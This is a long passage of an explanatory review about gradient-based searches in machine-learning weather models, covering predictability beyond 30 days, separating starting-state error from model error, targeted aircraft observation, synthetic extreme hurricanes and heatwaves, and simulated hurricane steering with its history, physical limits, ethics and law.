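Many meteorologists put the limit of detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks, because errors too small to observe grow quickly and spread to larger scales. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested this limit with 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. They first optimized a two-day forecast and then lengthened it three days at a time, because a search over the full period easily gets stuck. At ten days the average error fell by 86%, with improvements ranging from 77% to 91%.

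For 61 of the starting times, they used higher numerical precision and extended the search to 32 days. The optimized forecasts were about as accurate after 15 days as ordinary ones after 5. Meteorologists often consider a forecast useful if its anomaly correlation, which compares its departures from normal with the real ones, is at least 0.6. For the large-scale pressure pattern, the correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and some skill was still statistically detectable at 33 days.

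Vonich and Hakim checked several ways the result could be misleading. Blurring did not explain the improvement, since most variables kept realistic variation. Twelve cases with MERRA-2, a different reanalysis, gave similar improvements. The average correction strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 underestimates part of this flow. However, adding the average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, which are much harder to check.

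The test with Pangu-Weather was also less encouraging than it had been for the heatwave. Its average improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arose because GraphCast starts from two successive states and Pangu-Weather from one, so half of the optimized information was lost. But the gap also suggests that the search partly adapted the starting states to GraphCast's own errors.

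Vonich and Hakim discuss whether their search could be a kind of adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier give a wrong answer. They reply that attacks increase a model's error, while their search reduces it. This is not very reassuring, because some attacks also minimize an error, the distance from an answer the attacker has chosen. Their stronger reply is that a single starting state had to reproduce 56 successive atmospheric states over two weeks, and that in the 32-day searches the adjustable inputs had only about 1.6% as many numbers as the record they had to match. Still, weather varies smoothly in space and time, so that record contains far less independent information than its size suggests.

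### A wrong start or a wrong model?

As in the one-number model, a misfit alone isn't enough to tell whether the starting state or the model is wrong. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, found the same ambiguity in GraphCast in November. This time they kept the ERA5 starting state and adjusted the model separately for each of 36 forecasts. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to them. With 90,112 adjustable numbers, about 0.25% of GraphCast's weight count, they cut the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as they had by changing the starting state.

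Adjusting the starting state and the weights together did not settle the matter, because the typical error in 500-hPa height over the ten days fell by between 74% and 80% whichever of the two the objective favoured changing.

Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather as a referee during the search. At each step, the program proposed one change to the starting state and another to GraphCast's weights. It kept the change to the starting state only if both models' forecasts improved. If only GraphCast's improved, it changed the weights instead. The table gives the reduction in the typical 500-hPa height error over ten days from the new starting state alone:

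| Search | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

The gap between the models narrowed from about 64 percentage points to about 10. When the team also applied the changes to the weights, GraphCast's improvement returned to 75%. Much of the apparent correction to the atmosphere was therefore probably compensating for GraphCast's own errors. Agreement between the two models doesn't prove that the starting state is better, since both learned from ERA5 and may share its biases. The new weights were not a general fix either, because with the original ERA5 state they improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse by the fifth.

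In a last experiment, Vonich and Hakim fitted a separate weight correction for each day of the forecast. This reduced the total error over ten days by 87%, compared with 79% from changing only the starting state, but no independent evidence showed that the extra corrections were real. They write that this result makes them less certain of their earlier view that the 30-day result is evidence of longer atmospheric predictability. GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from a suitably chosen start, but some of this may come from overfitting during the search. Running the optimized states in a physics-based model, or comparing them with observations that ERA5 did not use, would help to show how much.

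### Where to send the aircraft

Targeted observation means taking extra measurements where they are most likely to improve a particular forecast. Atmospheric River Reconnaissance, or AR Recon, does this for the long bands of moist air that bring much of the heaviest rain to the US West Coast. Its aircraft release dropsondes, instruments that measure the air as they fall. Ludtke, Bartlett and colleagues count 68 flights and 1,558 dropsondes in the 2026 season.

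Flight planners have used gradients from physics-based models for some time. *Diagnosing Forecast Sensitivity of Atmospheric Rivers Using an Adjoint* (Doyle and Reynolds, 2024) describes how the Naval Research Laboratory sent the AR Recon team sensitivity maps from the COAMPS adjoint throughout the winter of 2023–24. The maps usually covered forecasts 36 hours ahead. For longer forecasts, the sensitive regions lie further upstream, where aircraft struggle to reach them.

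The effect of a small change in the atmosphere can travel faster than the air. Doyle, Biernat and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Linking Two High-Impact Atmospheric River Events*, used the physics adjoint to study floods in Alaska and British Columbia in September 2024. Small changes to the atmosphere near Japan, mostly to its moisture, increased rain in the flooded regions by about 25% within three days, although the air took about five days to cross the Pacific. The effect travelled as a group of waves along the jet stream.

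Storm Pedro caused flooding in France and gusts of 36 metres per second in Spain in February 2026. Doyle and Lloveras used GraphCast to find where the storm's forecast was sensitive to conditions five days earlier. They compared GraphCast's forecast for 18 February with ERA5 over western Europe and the eastern Atlantic, then computed the gradient of the error with respect to the conditions on 13 February. The sensitive areas included three small troughs, a ridge and the Gulf Stream region. They also applied the gradient repeatedly, as Vonich and Hakim had, to find an optimal perturbation. Its largest initial changes were near the ridge, and its effects grew quickly as they moved downstream towards Europe.

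More than 20 research flights took place in the area between 13 and 19 February, but this map could not have guided the first of them because it depends on the weather of 18 February. Planners need a map they can compute in advance, and *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) suggests that this is possible. It measures error as an absolute difference and notes that the gradient of this error is the same as the gradient of the prediction, apart from the sign. For a single forecast value, the sensitive places are therefore known beforehand, and the later outcome shows only whether the forecast was too high or too low. With squared errors at many points, as in the Pedro study, the outcome also determines how much each point counts, so the map can change. Planners can avoid this problem by mapping the sensitivity of a forecast result such as total rainfall instead of the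 error, as the Navy's physics adjoint does.

The five-day range is also longer than the roughly 48 hours for which Doyle and Lloveras report agreement with physics adjoints. GraphCast's sensitive areas for Pedro tilted upstream with height, as they do in physics-based maps, but this encouraging evidence is indirect. The typhoon experiments in WRF are a more direct check at five days, though for a different kind of storm.

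Even a correct sensitivity map doesn't show where a measurement would help most, because that also depends on how uncertain the starting state is. Suppose the forecast changes by 3 units per degree at one location, where the temperature is uncertain by 0.1 degrees, and by 1 unit per degree at another, where it is uncertain by 1 degree. Temperature errors would change the forecast by about 0.3 units at the first location and about 1 unit at the second, so an aircraft taking measurements should go to the second. The measurement will help only if assimilating it also improves the forecasting centre's estimate of the starting state.

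This helps explain the mixed record of targeted observation. *Forecast-Ensemble-Based Active Binary-Threshold Query Design for Interval Data Assimilation* (2026) cites a review by Majumdar, who found that the benefits depend strongly on the aircraft or instrument, the model, the assimilation system and the choice of cases. Pu and colleagues cite some direct evidence for learned models. Li and others used FuXi to choose where to add observations and obtained better 24-hour forecasts of typhoon tracks.

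Researchers can also use learned models to trace a forecast back to individual readings. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) does this for a version of ECMWF's experimental system that forecasts directly from observations. For a storm that reached Ireland in November 2022, the satellite readings that most affected the pressure forecast lay just west of the country for the one-day forecast and further out over the Atlantic for the two- and three-day forecasts. A flight planner has to decide which new readings to take, but this calculation only shows which existing ones affected a forecast.

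Targeted observation has an epistemic objective, a better estimate or forecast, but it requires a physical action. Unlike a 4D-Var search, it can involve sending an aircraft across an ocean, which changes the readings available for the next analysis. The dropsondes are meant to measure the storm, not to alter it.

People still decide whether and where to fly AR Recon missions. *Atmospheric river reconnaissance mission planning* describes sensitivity tools that support flight planning and a Mission Director who guides the decision. Davis (2026), in *Some Closing Remarks*, told a workshop on these campaigns that machine learning was emerging rapidly but was not yet the driving force. Doyle and Lloveras propose linking learned sensitivity maps to autonomous observing systems. If those systems could move themselves, as self-steering balloons do, they could follow a sensitivity map without a person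 approving each change of course.

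## Can the search produce an extreme storm or heatwave to order?

Vonich and Hakim took the target for their heatwave search from recorded weather, but a researcher can also search for weather that never happened. Observations can't show whether such a target is right, so the researcher mainly has to check how far the new starting state is from the real one and whether the model's path from there to the target is physically sound.

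Hakim and Agrawal use this method to create gray swans, extreme events that are plausible but have not yet happened. Weather records are too short to contain many such extremes, so researchers usually run a model many times and search the results for them. *Extremes on Rewind* (Lin, Chien and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection with 7,424 forecasts for each of 92 starting dates, which takes up about two petabytes. A gradient-based search looks for the chosen event directly.

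### The objective, term by term

In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy turned west into New Jersey on a track with no precedent in the record. Hakim and Agrawal wanted to know whether small changes to the atmosphere could have given Fiona a similar end. Their objective has three terms:

$$J = (h - g)^2 + \frac{\alpha_i}{N}\sum (T_0 - T_{\text{ERA5}})^2 + \frac{\alpha_t}{N}\sum (\Phi_1 - \Phi_0)^2$$

The first term describes the storm. In it, $h$ is the height at which the pressure equals 1000 hectopascals (hPa), forecast 48 hours ahead at the grid point closest to Sandy's landfall. In a deep low, the sea-level pressure is below 1000 hPa, so this height is negative. The target $g$ was $-1{,}000$ metres, equivalent to a sea-level pressure of about 890 hPa, compared with Sandy's lowest of 940 hPa. The target was deliberately extreme because the objective does not reward deepening the storm beyond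 it.

The second term penalizes departures from the real atmosphere by comparing the starting temperatures $T_0$ with those in ERA5 at $N$ points. The third limits short-lived noise by comparing the height of the pressure surfaces at the start, $\Phi_0$, with their height one hour later, $\Phi_1$. The reconstruction from barometer readings uses a similar penalty for the same purpose. Hakim and Agrawal scaled the temperatures and heights by their typical variation across the map so the terms could be added.

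Unlike the weights in 4D-Var, $\alpha_i$ is arbitrary, and Hakim and Agrawal leave the choice to the user. It largely determines how bad the storm gets. At the standard setting, the search lowered the pressure to 919 hPa. A penalty five times as strong gave 940 hPa, the same as Sandy, and one ten times as strong gave 950 hPa. With no penalty, the pressure fell to 896 hPa, so close to the target that the target itself was probably the limit. The method therefore finds the worst Fiona only within a distance that someone has chosen.

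### Fiona turns west

The first 100 to 200 of the 1,000 optimization steps moved the forecast storm west and then southwest to the target, and the rest mostly made it stronger. In the final forecast, Fiona stays near its original track for about 36 hours, then turns sharply towards the coast. Its central pressure falls by 33 hPa in the last 12 hours to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the control forecast, which started from the unchanged ERA5 state.

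The search did this mainly by slightly weakening a trough in the jet stream upstream of the hurricane and moving the trough slightly west. The trough and the hurricane remain separate in the control, but rotate around each other and merge in the optimized forecast. Hakim and Agrawal applied the changes in parts to see which mattered. The changes around the hurricane alone only delayed its movement north, while the changes everywhere else produced a storm of 954 hPa, much closer to the full result.

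They also ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes to the starting temperatures, about as large on average as the optimized changes. None came close to the optimized storm in position or strength. This is partly to be expected, because a random change is spread over many directions. Suppose a forecast depends on 10,000 independent numbers, and only one combination of changes turns the storm. A random change of the same overall size typically has a hundredth of its length in that direction. The experiment shows how specific the required change is, but it can't be used to estimate the odds of such a storm, because the differences between one day's weather and another's aren't random noise.

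Weather balloon records give a better idea of how unusual the event would be. As the storm begins to deepen rapidly, the trough's lowest temperature at 500 hPa is $-22$°C. The record low for that date and hour at Wallops Island, Virginia, where measurements go back to 1963, is $-21$°C. At nearby Sterling, a balloon once measured $-23$°C at almost the same time of year. The trough is thus close to the coldest measured in the area in late September, and a hurricane would have to arrive at the same time.

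The result also depended on how long the changes had to develop. A search that started 24 hours before the target time found much the same storm. When the search started only 12 hours before, the changes could not turn Fiona in time, so the search produced a separate storm on the coast and left the hurricane near its usual track. This solution was valid because the objective specified only the pressure at one point, not which storm should cause it.

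The same settings worked for four other hurricanes that had moved north over the western Atlantic:

| Hurricane | Length of forecast | Lowest pressure at the end, control | Lowest pressure at the end, optimized | Change in the storm's starting pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 2 days | 976 hPa | 919 hPa | −8 hPa |
| Lee (2023) | 3 days | 985 hPa | 929 hPa | −1 hPa |
| Humberto (2019) | 4 days | 984 hPa | 936 hPa | 0 |
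| Maria (2017) | 3 days | 989 hPa | 930 hPa | 0 |
| Gonzalo (2014) | 2 days | 986 hPa | 922 hPa | −4 hPa |

All five storms were deeper than Sandy, so the result is not limited to Fiona. But the model's 2.8-degree grid is far too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core. The real Fiona had a central pressure of 930 to 935 hPa during those two days, while the control run began at 987 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal call the unresolved core a major weakness and note that the surroundings may look so important only because the model can barely represent the hurricane.

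The optimized starting state also produced the storm in two finer versions of NeuralGCM. The storm reached 927 hPa on a 1.4-degree grid and 929 hPa on a 0.7-degree grid, with its centre within one coarse grid cell of the original. This agreement is encouraging because the neural networks in these versions were trained separately. But all three models use the same kind of physics solver and learned from ERA5, and even a 0.7-degree grid is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's eye. Nobody has yet reported running the storm in a conventional high-resolution model.

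### A longer heatwave

Hakim and Agrawal adapted their technique from Whittaker and Di Luca (2026), in *Constructing extreme heatwave storylines with differentiable climate models*, who had used NeuralGCM to intensify the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021. Their objective was

$$L = \beta\,\frac{T_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{T}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{(\Delta x_i)^2}{(\Delta x_{\text{ref},i})^2}$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the forecast temperature averaged over the region and five days, and $T_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed typical value. There is no target temperature. Because $\bar{T}$ is in the denominator, more heat always lowers the first term. Only the second term limits the search, by penalizing changes $\Delta x_i$ to each of seven starting variables, including temperature, humidity and wind, relative to a typical size for that variable.

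Whittaker and Di Luca started from the ERA5 state of 21 June, eight days before the heatwave's peak. A search of 50 steps reached a peak of 37.0°C, and another of 75 steps reached 38.9°C. For comparison, they made 75 forecasts with a version of NeuralGCM that has built-in random variation. The optimized heatwave was up to 3.7°C more intense than the most extreme of these.

By the same measure, ERA5 reached nearly 40°C on 29 June, slightly above either optimized peak, so the 3.7°C is not an increase over the real heatwave. NeuralGCM runs too cool in this event, and its ordinary forecast from eight days ahead fell about 6°C short. The search did prolong the heat, which declined after 29 June in reality but lasted through 1 July in the optimized forecasts, under a stronger ridge of high pressure. Whittaker and Di Luca attribute this to their objective, which rewards a high average over five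 days rather than a single hot afternoon.

The starting states are also further from the real one than in Vonich and Hakim's search. The largest changes were about 5°C and 8 metres per second, compared with 1°C and 1 metre per second in theirs. Whittaker and Di Luca note that nearly all of these maximum changes are within the range of their 75 forecasts. Those changes are therefore plausible individually, but this doesn't show that they would occur together.

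In the public review of the preprint, *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025), one referee asked whether a single optimized run might have succeeded by luck. The final paper reports that both searches beat all 75 ordinary forecasts, and did so again when Whittaker and Di Luca repeated them on a 1.4-degree grid. Another referee asked what had caused the heat, since likely drivers such as wind and humidity mostly stayed within their ordinary range. The paper suggests a combination of factors but does not identify it, which matters for learning how such heatwaves form.

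The claimed saving in computation is also uncertain. Whittaker and Di Luca put it at 33% by comparing 50 optimization steps with 75 forecasts. This assumes that a step takes as much computation as a forecast, although each step needs a backward pass as well as a forward run. They also had to find workable settings by trial and error, and some of the failed attempts made the simulation unstable.

On the other hand, the search may underestimate how hot a heatwave could get, because NeuralGCM leaves out the feedback between soil and air that makes heatwaves worse when the soil is dry. Whittaker and Di Luca cite an experiment by Duan and others in which differences in soil moisture alone changed peak temperatures by about 3°C. They recommend running their starting states in a conventional forecasting model, which would include this effect and might expose errors specific to NeuralGCM.

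### Stress tests without odds

In both experiments the optimizer searches for a disaster, but it only produces information. A meteorologist can learn from the Fiona search, for example, that a slightly different trough might have brought the hurricane ashore. The intended use of the result can't be inferred from the objective alone. An emergency planner could minimize the same formula as someone who wanted to send a hurricane to New Jersey, although the second person would also need a way to change the real atmosphere.

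Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms for emergency planning, infrastructure design, insurance and the training of other models. Emergency planning seems the best fit for now. A city can rehearse for a hurricane that looks harmless until 12 hours before it arrives, even if it doesn't know exactly how likely one is. Engineers who design a sea wall or a power line need to know the strongest winds, which depend on the part of the storm that the model can't resolve. Insurers need a probability, but the search doesn't distinguish a storm that comes once a century from one that comes once in 10,000 years. If the storm would cause $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year in the first case and $1 million in the second. Any of these users would also want to rule out model exploitation, in which the optimizer reaches its target through the model's errors.

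This is difficult partly because each search stays close to one real starting state. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate by Hall and Sobel, based on a 50,000-year simulation, that a track like Sandy's occurs about once in 700 years. That estimate covers every route to such a landfall, not only those that begin near Sandy's real starting state. Lin and colleagues explored more of these routes without a gradient-based search, using cBottle-video, a model that generates 66 hours of weather at once. They fixed the last frame to Sandy's landfall and generated 1,000 possible histories. At the start of these histories, the storm was typically about 440 km from Sandy's real position.

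Many of the histories may be impossible. As a test, the team gave the model a Texas heatwave in August as the first frame and a February freeze as the last, and it filled in the 66 hours between them without any sign of a problem. Lin and colleagues conclude that users will probably need to run the generated starting states forward in a physics-based model to check whether they lead to the right storm. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) partly addresses the missing odds by steering a model from the same family towards tropical cyclones and estimating how likely each result would have been without the steering.

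The most convincing probabilities so far come from a method that simulates the weather with a physics-based model. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, ran 400 simulations of a summer month in PlaSim, a relatively simple climate model. At set times, an emulator forecast how each simulation would turn out. The program copied those that seemed to be heading for a heatwave and stopped others, without using gradients. It also weighted each simulation to correct for this selection. If it made two copies of a simulation, for example, each counted half as much, so the extra heatwaves didn't inflate the estimated probability.

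The team checked the results against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations. The 400 guided simulations gave accurate frequencies even for heatwaves expected once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary ones were reliable only up to about once-in-50-year heatwaves. When the emulator generated the weather by itself, it got the frequencies wrong even for events expected every few decades, but it was still good enough to pick out promising simulations. These frequencies are for PlaSim's climate, and Lancelin and colleagues leave open how closely they match frequencies in the real climate.

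## Could the same search steer a real storm?

The idea of using computers to steer storms is older than computer forecasting. In October 1945 Vladimir Zworykin, an RCA engineer known for his work on television, drafted a proposal for machines that would predict the weather and help people control it. According to Martin's *Numerical Weather Prediction from The Mind of von Neumann to Reality*, the mathematician John von Neumann contributed to the 11-page draft. ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, began running only that December.

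Zworykin wanted computers to forecast the weather, then work out how it would respond to added energy or a changed surface. His eventual goal, quoted in Fleming's *The Climate Engineers*, was to channel the world's weather to "minimize the damage from catastrophic disturbances". A rapid-response force might pour oil on the sea, light fires or set off bombs to turn a storm away from a city. Von Neumann replied that he agreed completely. Fleming sums up von Neumann's outlook in a motto: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control."

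The motto makes some physical sense. In unstable weather, a small deliberate change grows in the same way as the small errors that make forecasts fail.

The US Navy funded von Neumann's meteorology project in 1946, and his group made the first computer forecast in 1950. The Weather Guys' *Did the notion of numerical weather prediction turn out as originally expected?* (2017) calls weather control the main aim of the early work and prediction a side benefit. Martin puts more weight on von Neumann's wish to show what computers could do. Control was at least one of the aims, and it gave researchers a reason to build models. The American Institute of Physics history *Climate Modification Schemes* explains that nobody could tell how the atmosphere would respond to an intervention without trying or simulating it.

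From 1962 to 1981, the US government's Project Stormfury tested whether seeding clouds with silver iodide would weaken hurricanes, but it never confirmed a reliable effect. The project targeted the storm's core and had no way to calculate which change would be most effective.

### Minimizing the damage

In the early 2000s, Ross Hoffman and his colleagues at a US research company used 4D-Var to calculate such changes. Their work, like all the other steering studies described here, was done in computer simulations, not on real storms.

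Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues, in *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, kept the search for a small change to the starting state but replaced the observations with an estimate of wind damage:

$$J = \sum \frac{(x_0 - u_0)^2}{S^2} + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i D_i(t)\,P_i$$

The first term measures how far the altered starting state $x_0$ is from the original one, $u_0$, with $S$ putting different variables and heights on a common scale. In the second, $P_i$ is the value of the property at place $i$, and $D_i(t)$ is the fraction of it that the wind would destroy at time $t$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much damage counts against the size of the change. For a wind speed $V$ between 25 and 90 metres per second, the destroyed fraction is

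$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \cos\left(\pi\,\frac{V-25}{65}\right)\right]$$

The destroyed fraction rises from zero at a lower wind threshold to 100% at an upper one. Reducing the wind from 60 to 40 metres per second lowers it from 56% to 13%. The program found the gradient with the adjoint of MM5, a physics-based regional model, and adjusted the starting state up to ten times.

The first test was Hurricane Iniki, which struck Hawaii in 1992. The objective counted damage only at the end of a six-hour simulation. The search, which could change only temperatures, cooled the air over the storm's warm centre and added a complicated pattern of warming and cooling around it. At hour six, the winds had dropped to about the damage threshold or below. They then rose again rapidly, which the objective did not penalize.

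For Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida the same year, the team counted damage every 15 minutes from hour four to hour six. Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner, in *Using 4D-Var to Minimize Property Damage in an MM5-Simulated Hurricane*, report that the winds near Miami stayed lower for those two hours and then strengthened again. They had hoped to push the storm 150 km further south, where its winds would have done less damage, but the track hardly moved. The winds that steer a hurricane extend over a large area, and within six hours it was apparently easier to weaken the storm than to move it against them. An earlier Iniki experiment did move the storm, because its objective specified a target position instead of low damage.

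The changes still worked when the team applied them in a version of MM5 with a grid three times finer and more realistic physics. Energy was a bigger problem, because a similar Iniki experiment needed about 3% of the annual output of all US nuclear power plants. Hoffman and his colleagues imagined supplying it from a solar power station in orbit, which would heat chosen layers of air with microwaves and might deliver 6 gigawatts. US reactors then produced roughly 770 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so one station would need about five months to supply the energy that the simulation added in an instant. The Iniki solution also required cooling the storm's centre, which a microwave beam can't do.

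They found that halving the grid spacing more than halved the energy, probably because a finer grid lets the search place its changes more precisely. Five more halvings at that rate would cut the energy by a factor of more than 30, but the trend comes from preliminary runs. They estimated that active control of large-scale weather might become a reality in 40 to 50 years.

### Moving Hurricane Sandy in an emulator

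A newer approach changes the air that steers the hurricane rather than the hurricane itself. *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (Huang, 2026) tested this on Hurricane Sandy with Aurora, a fully learned emulator. Each seven-day run started on 23 October 2012, when the storm was in the Caribbean. In Aurora's forecast without these changes, Sandy turned towards New Jersey, as the real storm did.

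Huang chose where to intervene without using gradients through Aurora. In the Caribbean, Huang used the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures how quickly neighbouring parcels of air drift apart. If a small separation grows in proportion to $e^{\Lambda t}$, an exponent $\Lambda$ of 1.5 per day makes it about 20 times larger in two days. Huang calculated the exponents from the winds at the starting time and picked three sites with values of about 1.5 to 1.6, between 500 and 1,500 km from the storm.

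Within 300 km of each site, the program simulated an extreme form of cloud seeding. It froze up to 60% of the water vapour in moist air, which released heat, and then continued the forecast with Aurora. In the lowest of the three layers, the air warmed by about 21°C and its relative humidity fell from about 86% to 17%.

For the Pacific, Huang tested a grid of 25 sites by warming the air around one at a time by up to 2.5°C, over an area many hundreds of kilometres wide. The three sites at 165° west worked best, so the final experiments changed all three at once.

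| Change to the starting state | Shift in Sandy's position after seven days |
|---|---|
| Three chosen Caribbean sites, 60% freezing | 361 km |
| Three random Caribbean sites, average of five draws | 98 km |
| Chosen Caribbean sites, 30% freezing | 121 km |
| Chosen Caribbean sites, 10% freezing (near-realistic) | 9 km |
| Three Pacific sites, broad warming of 2.5°C | 508 km |
| Three Pacific sites, 60% freezing | 579 km |

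In the main Caribbean experiment, the storm was about 36 km off its original track after five days. It then reached the region where a trough of low pressure had turned it west in the ordinary forecast. Because of the small difference in position, it missed that turn and headed southeast into the open Atlantic. The Pacific changes traveled to the same region as waves along the jet stream, covering about 8,000 km in 90 hours.

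The experiment illustrates well how a storm can amplify a small displacement, but several things weaken it as evidence about steering. It used only five random draws. The heating also depended on how moist the air was, and the program changed only air above 75% relative humidity, so some of the random sites may have received less heat than the chosen ones. In the Pacific, the flow diagnostic did worse than the average survey site (100 km against 168 km). Huang also picked the best sites after seeing how they affected this storm, so the 508 km is not an independent test of how well the method would pick sites for the next one.

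Aurora's training data also included Sandy, but probably no sudden 21°C jump over such a large area. The model doesn't enforce conservation of energy or mass. Huang doesn't report running the altered starting states in a physics-based model, a check that Pu and colleagues made for their typhoons.

The study measured only how far the storm moved, not whether it went somewhere better. It was lucky that Sandy went out to sea. A gradient-based search like the one used on Hurricane Fiona could aim for a particular destination, but it would have to be limited to changes that some device could make.

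Huang puts the threshold for a large effect at a freezing efficiency of 20 to 25%, well above what real seeding achieves, and presents the work as a theoretical study of sensitivity. The effect also depends on the size of each seeding site, and shrinking the radius from 300 km to 100 km reduced the shift from 361 km to 18 km.

### Searches that need no adjoint

Hoffman's experiments treated one simulation as reality and gave the search perfect information about it. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, object that this removes the main difficulty, because the instability that makes control efficient also makes the storm hard to predict. Their test also used a simulation in place of the real atmosphere, but gave the controller only noisy measurements of it.

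Ensemble Kalman Control compares many forecasts, as the ensemble Kalman filter does, but treats the target as if it were an observation. Suppose the forecasts' central pressures have a variance of 1 and their covariance with moisture at one place is $-0.3$, so drier air there goes with higher pressure and a weaker storm. If the target also has an assumed error variance of 1, the filter changes the moisture by $-0.3/(1+1) = -0.15$ grams per kilogram for each hectopascal of desired increase in pressure. To raise the pressure by 5 hectopascals, it would remove 0.75 grams per kilogram.

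Sawada and colleagues tried to raise the central pressure of an idealized cyclone from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, using 100 forecasts. Every hour for three days, the controller could remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the centre. The storm weakened in all but the most restrictive of six settings, which ranged from changing almost the whole area to changing only a few places. Among the successful searches, the more selective ones mostly dried the air about 250 km from the centre, which reduced the moisture supply to the storm's tallest clouds.

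Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, but it had to cut evaporation from the sea there by roughly 25 to 50%, and the location kept moving. The simulation that stood in for the real storm also used the same model as the forecasts, so the test included uncertainty about the starting state but no model error. Sawada and colleagues write that they did not aim to show that cyclones are controllable.

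The filter assumes that effects grow roughly in proportion to their causes. Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control*, use its result only as a first guess. Their program runs the full model on many random variations of that guess, then averages the variations, giving more weight to those that score well. This suppressed extremes better than the filter alone in two simplified models, but the team says weather control is still far from operational use.

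Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control*, use the older approach of changing one number at a time. They ran a small simulation of a rain cloud 3,880 times to build a table of how changing each grid cell affects the rainfall. This took about four hours, but it would be infeasible for a global model. A standard optimization program then found the smallest set of changes that should reduce the rain by 10% everywhere, and the full simulation came close to that result.

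How the search measures the size of a change affects how practical its answer is. Suppose that changing two cells by $a$ and $b$ changes the rainfall by $3a + b$, and that the target is a change of 3. Minimizing $a^2 + b^2$ gives $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, which requires intervening in both cells. Minimizing $|a| + |b|$ gives $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which requires intervening in only one. Ohtsuka and colleagues likewise found that minimizing the sum of absolute values concentrated the changes to their cloud in fewer cells.

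### The case for trying, and the objections

*Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) argues for research into steering storms. It cites an estimate that weather and climate disasters cost $417 billion in 2024, of which insurers covered $154 billion. Regional flood defences are often designed for a once-in-a-century flood, and worse events overwhelm them. The essay proposes weather control for those events, as a supplement to dams, levees and insurance. It recommends starting with simulations of past disasters, then regional pilot studies, and only later limited operations under international oversight. Japan already has a research programme that aims to demonstrate by 2050 that weather modification is feasible, and China seeds clouds on a large scale to increase rain and suppress hail.

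The essay's optimism about energy is harder to accept. It reports that control needed less than 2% of the system's total energy in toy models of the atmosphere, but no existing device could supply anything close to 2% of the energy in the real jet stream. It also calls the changes in its Aurora experiments small and local, but they warmed the air by roughly 7 to 10°C. Real cloud seeding increases precipitation by 5 to 15% over areas of 1,000 to 10,000 square kilometres, whereas each of the three circles in the main Sandy experiment covered about 280,000 square kilometres, more than the area of the United Kingdom.

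Timing is a problem even with a better device. A small change needs days to grow, but that far ahead, forecasters often don't know whether a storm will strike. Waiting for a reliable forecast leaves less time for the change to grow, so the intervention must be larger. Repeated small corrections, as in Ensemble Kalman Control, might help, but they require good measurements and a way to act quickly over a moving storm.

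Successfully steering a storm can move the harm to someone else, as Hoffman and his colleagues acknowledged in their paper on Iniki and Andrew. People in New Orleans might want a hurricane gone, while farmers in the Midwest might need the rain it would have brought. Their damage formula had no term for rain. In the property map for Andrew, urban grid points started with a value of 10,000, and land far from any city had a value of 1. An optimizer using that map would allow total destruction at thousands of rural points to save one in a city. These numbers were a rough stand-in for property values in a prototype, but any real system would need a similar map, and someone would have to decide what goes into it.

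People hit by a storm after an intervention would want to know whether the intervention was to blame. Nobody can observe the track the storm would have taken otherwise, so the answer depends on a forecast. FuXi's five-day forecasts for the twelve typhoons discussed earlier were wrong by 272 km on average, so a shift of 361 km after seven days could be hard to tell from an ordinary forecast error. Huang and colleagues propose comparing large sets of simulations with and without the intervention. This could give a probability that the intervention was to blame, but a court would still have to trust the model.

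The history of rainmaking suggests that people will sue even when the effect is unproven. Fleming (2006) reports in *The pathological history of weather and climate modification* that General Electric handed its cloud-seeding research to the military because it feared lawsuits over side effects. Communities downwind of seeding projects hired lawyers to argue that others had stolen their rain. In 1972, a disastrous flood in South Dakota followed a government rainmaking operation there and led to a class action. Steering a hurricane would likewise give people an operator to sue.

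International law deals mainly with weather as a weapon. Between 1967 and 1972, the US military flew more than 2,600 secret cloud-seeding missions over Southeast Asia, partly to muddy North Vietnamese supply routes. The public outcry helped to produce the 1977 UN convention on environmental modification, which entered into force the following year. It prohibits military or other hostile uses of environmental modification that have "widespread, longlasting or severe effects" on another member state. Its definition includes deliberately changing the dynamics of the atmosphere, so using a hurricane as a weapon could violate it. But the ban covers only hostile use, so a government that pushed a hurricane away from its own coast to protect its citizens would probably not breach it, even if the storm then struck a neighbouring country.

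## What separates an objective about knowing the weather from one about changing it?

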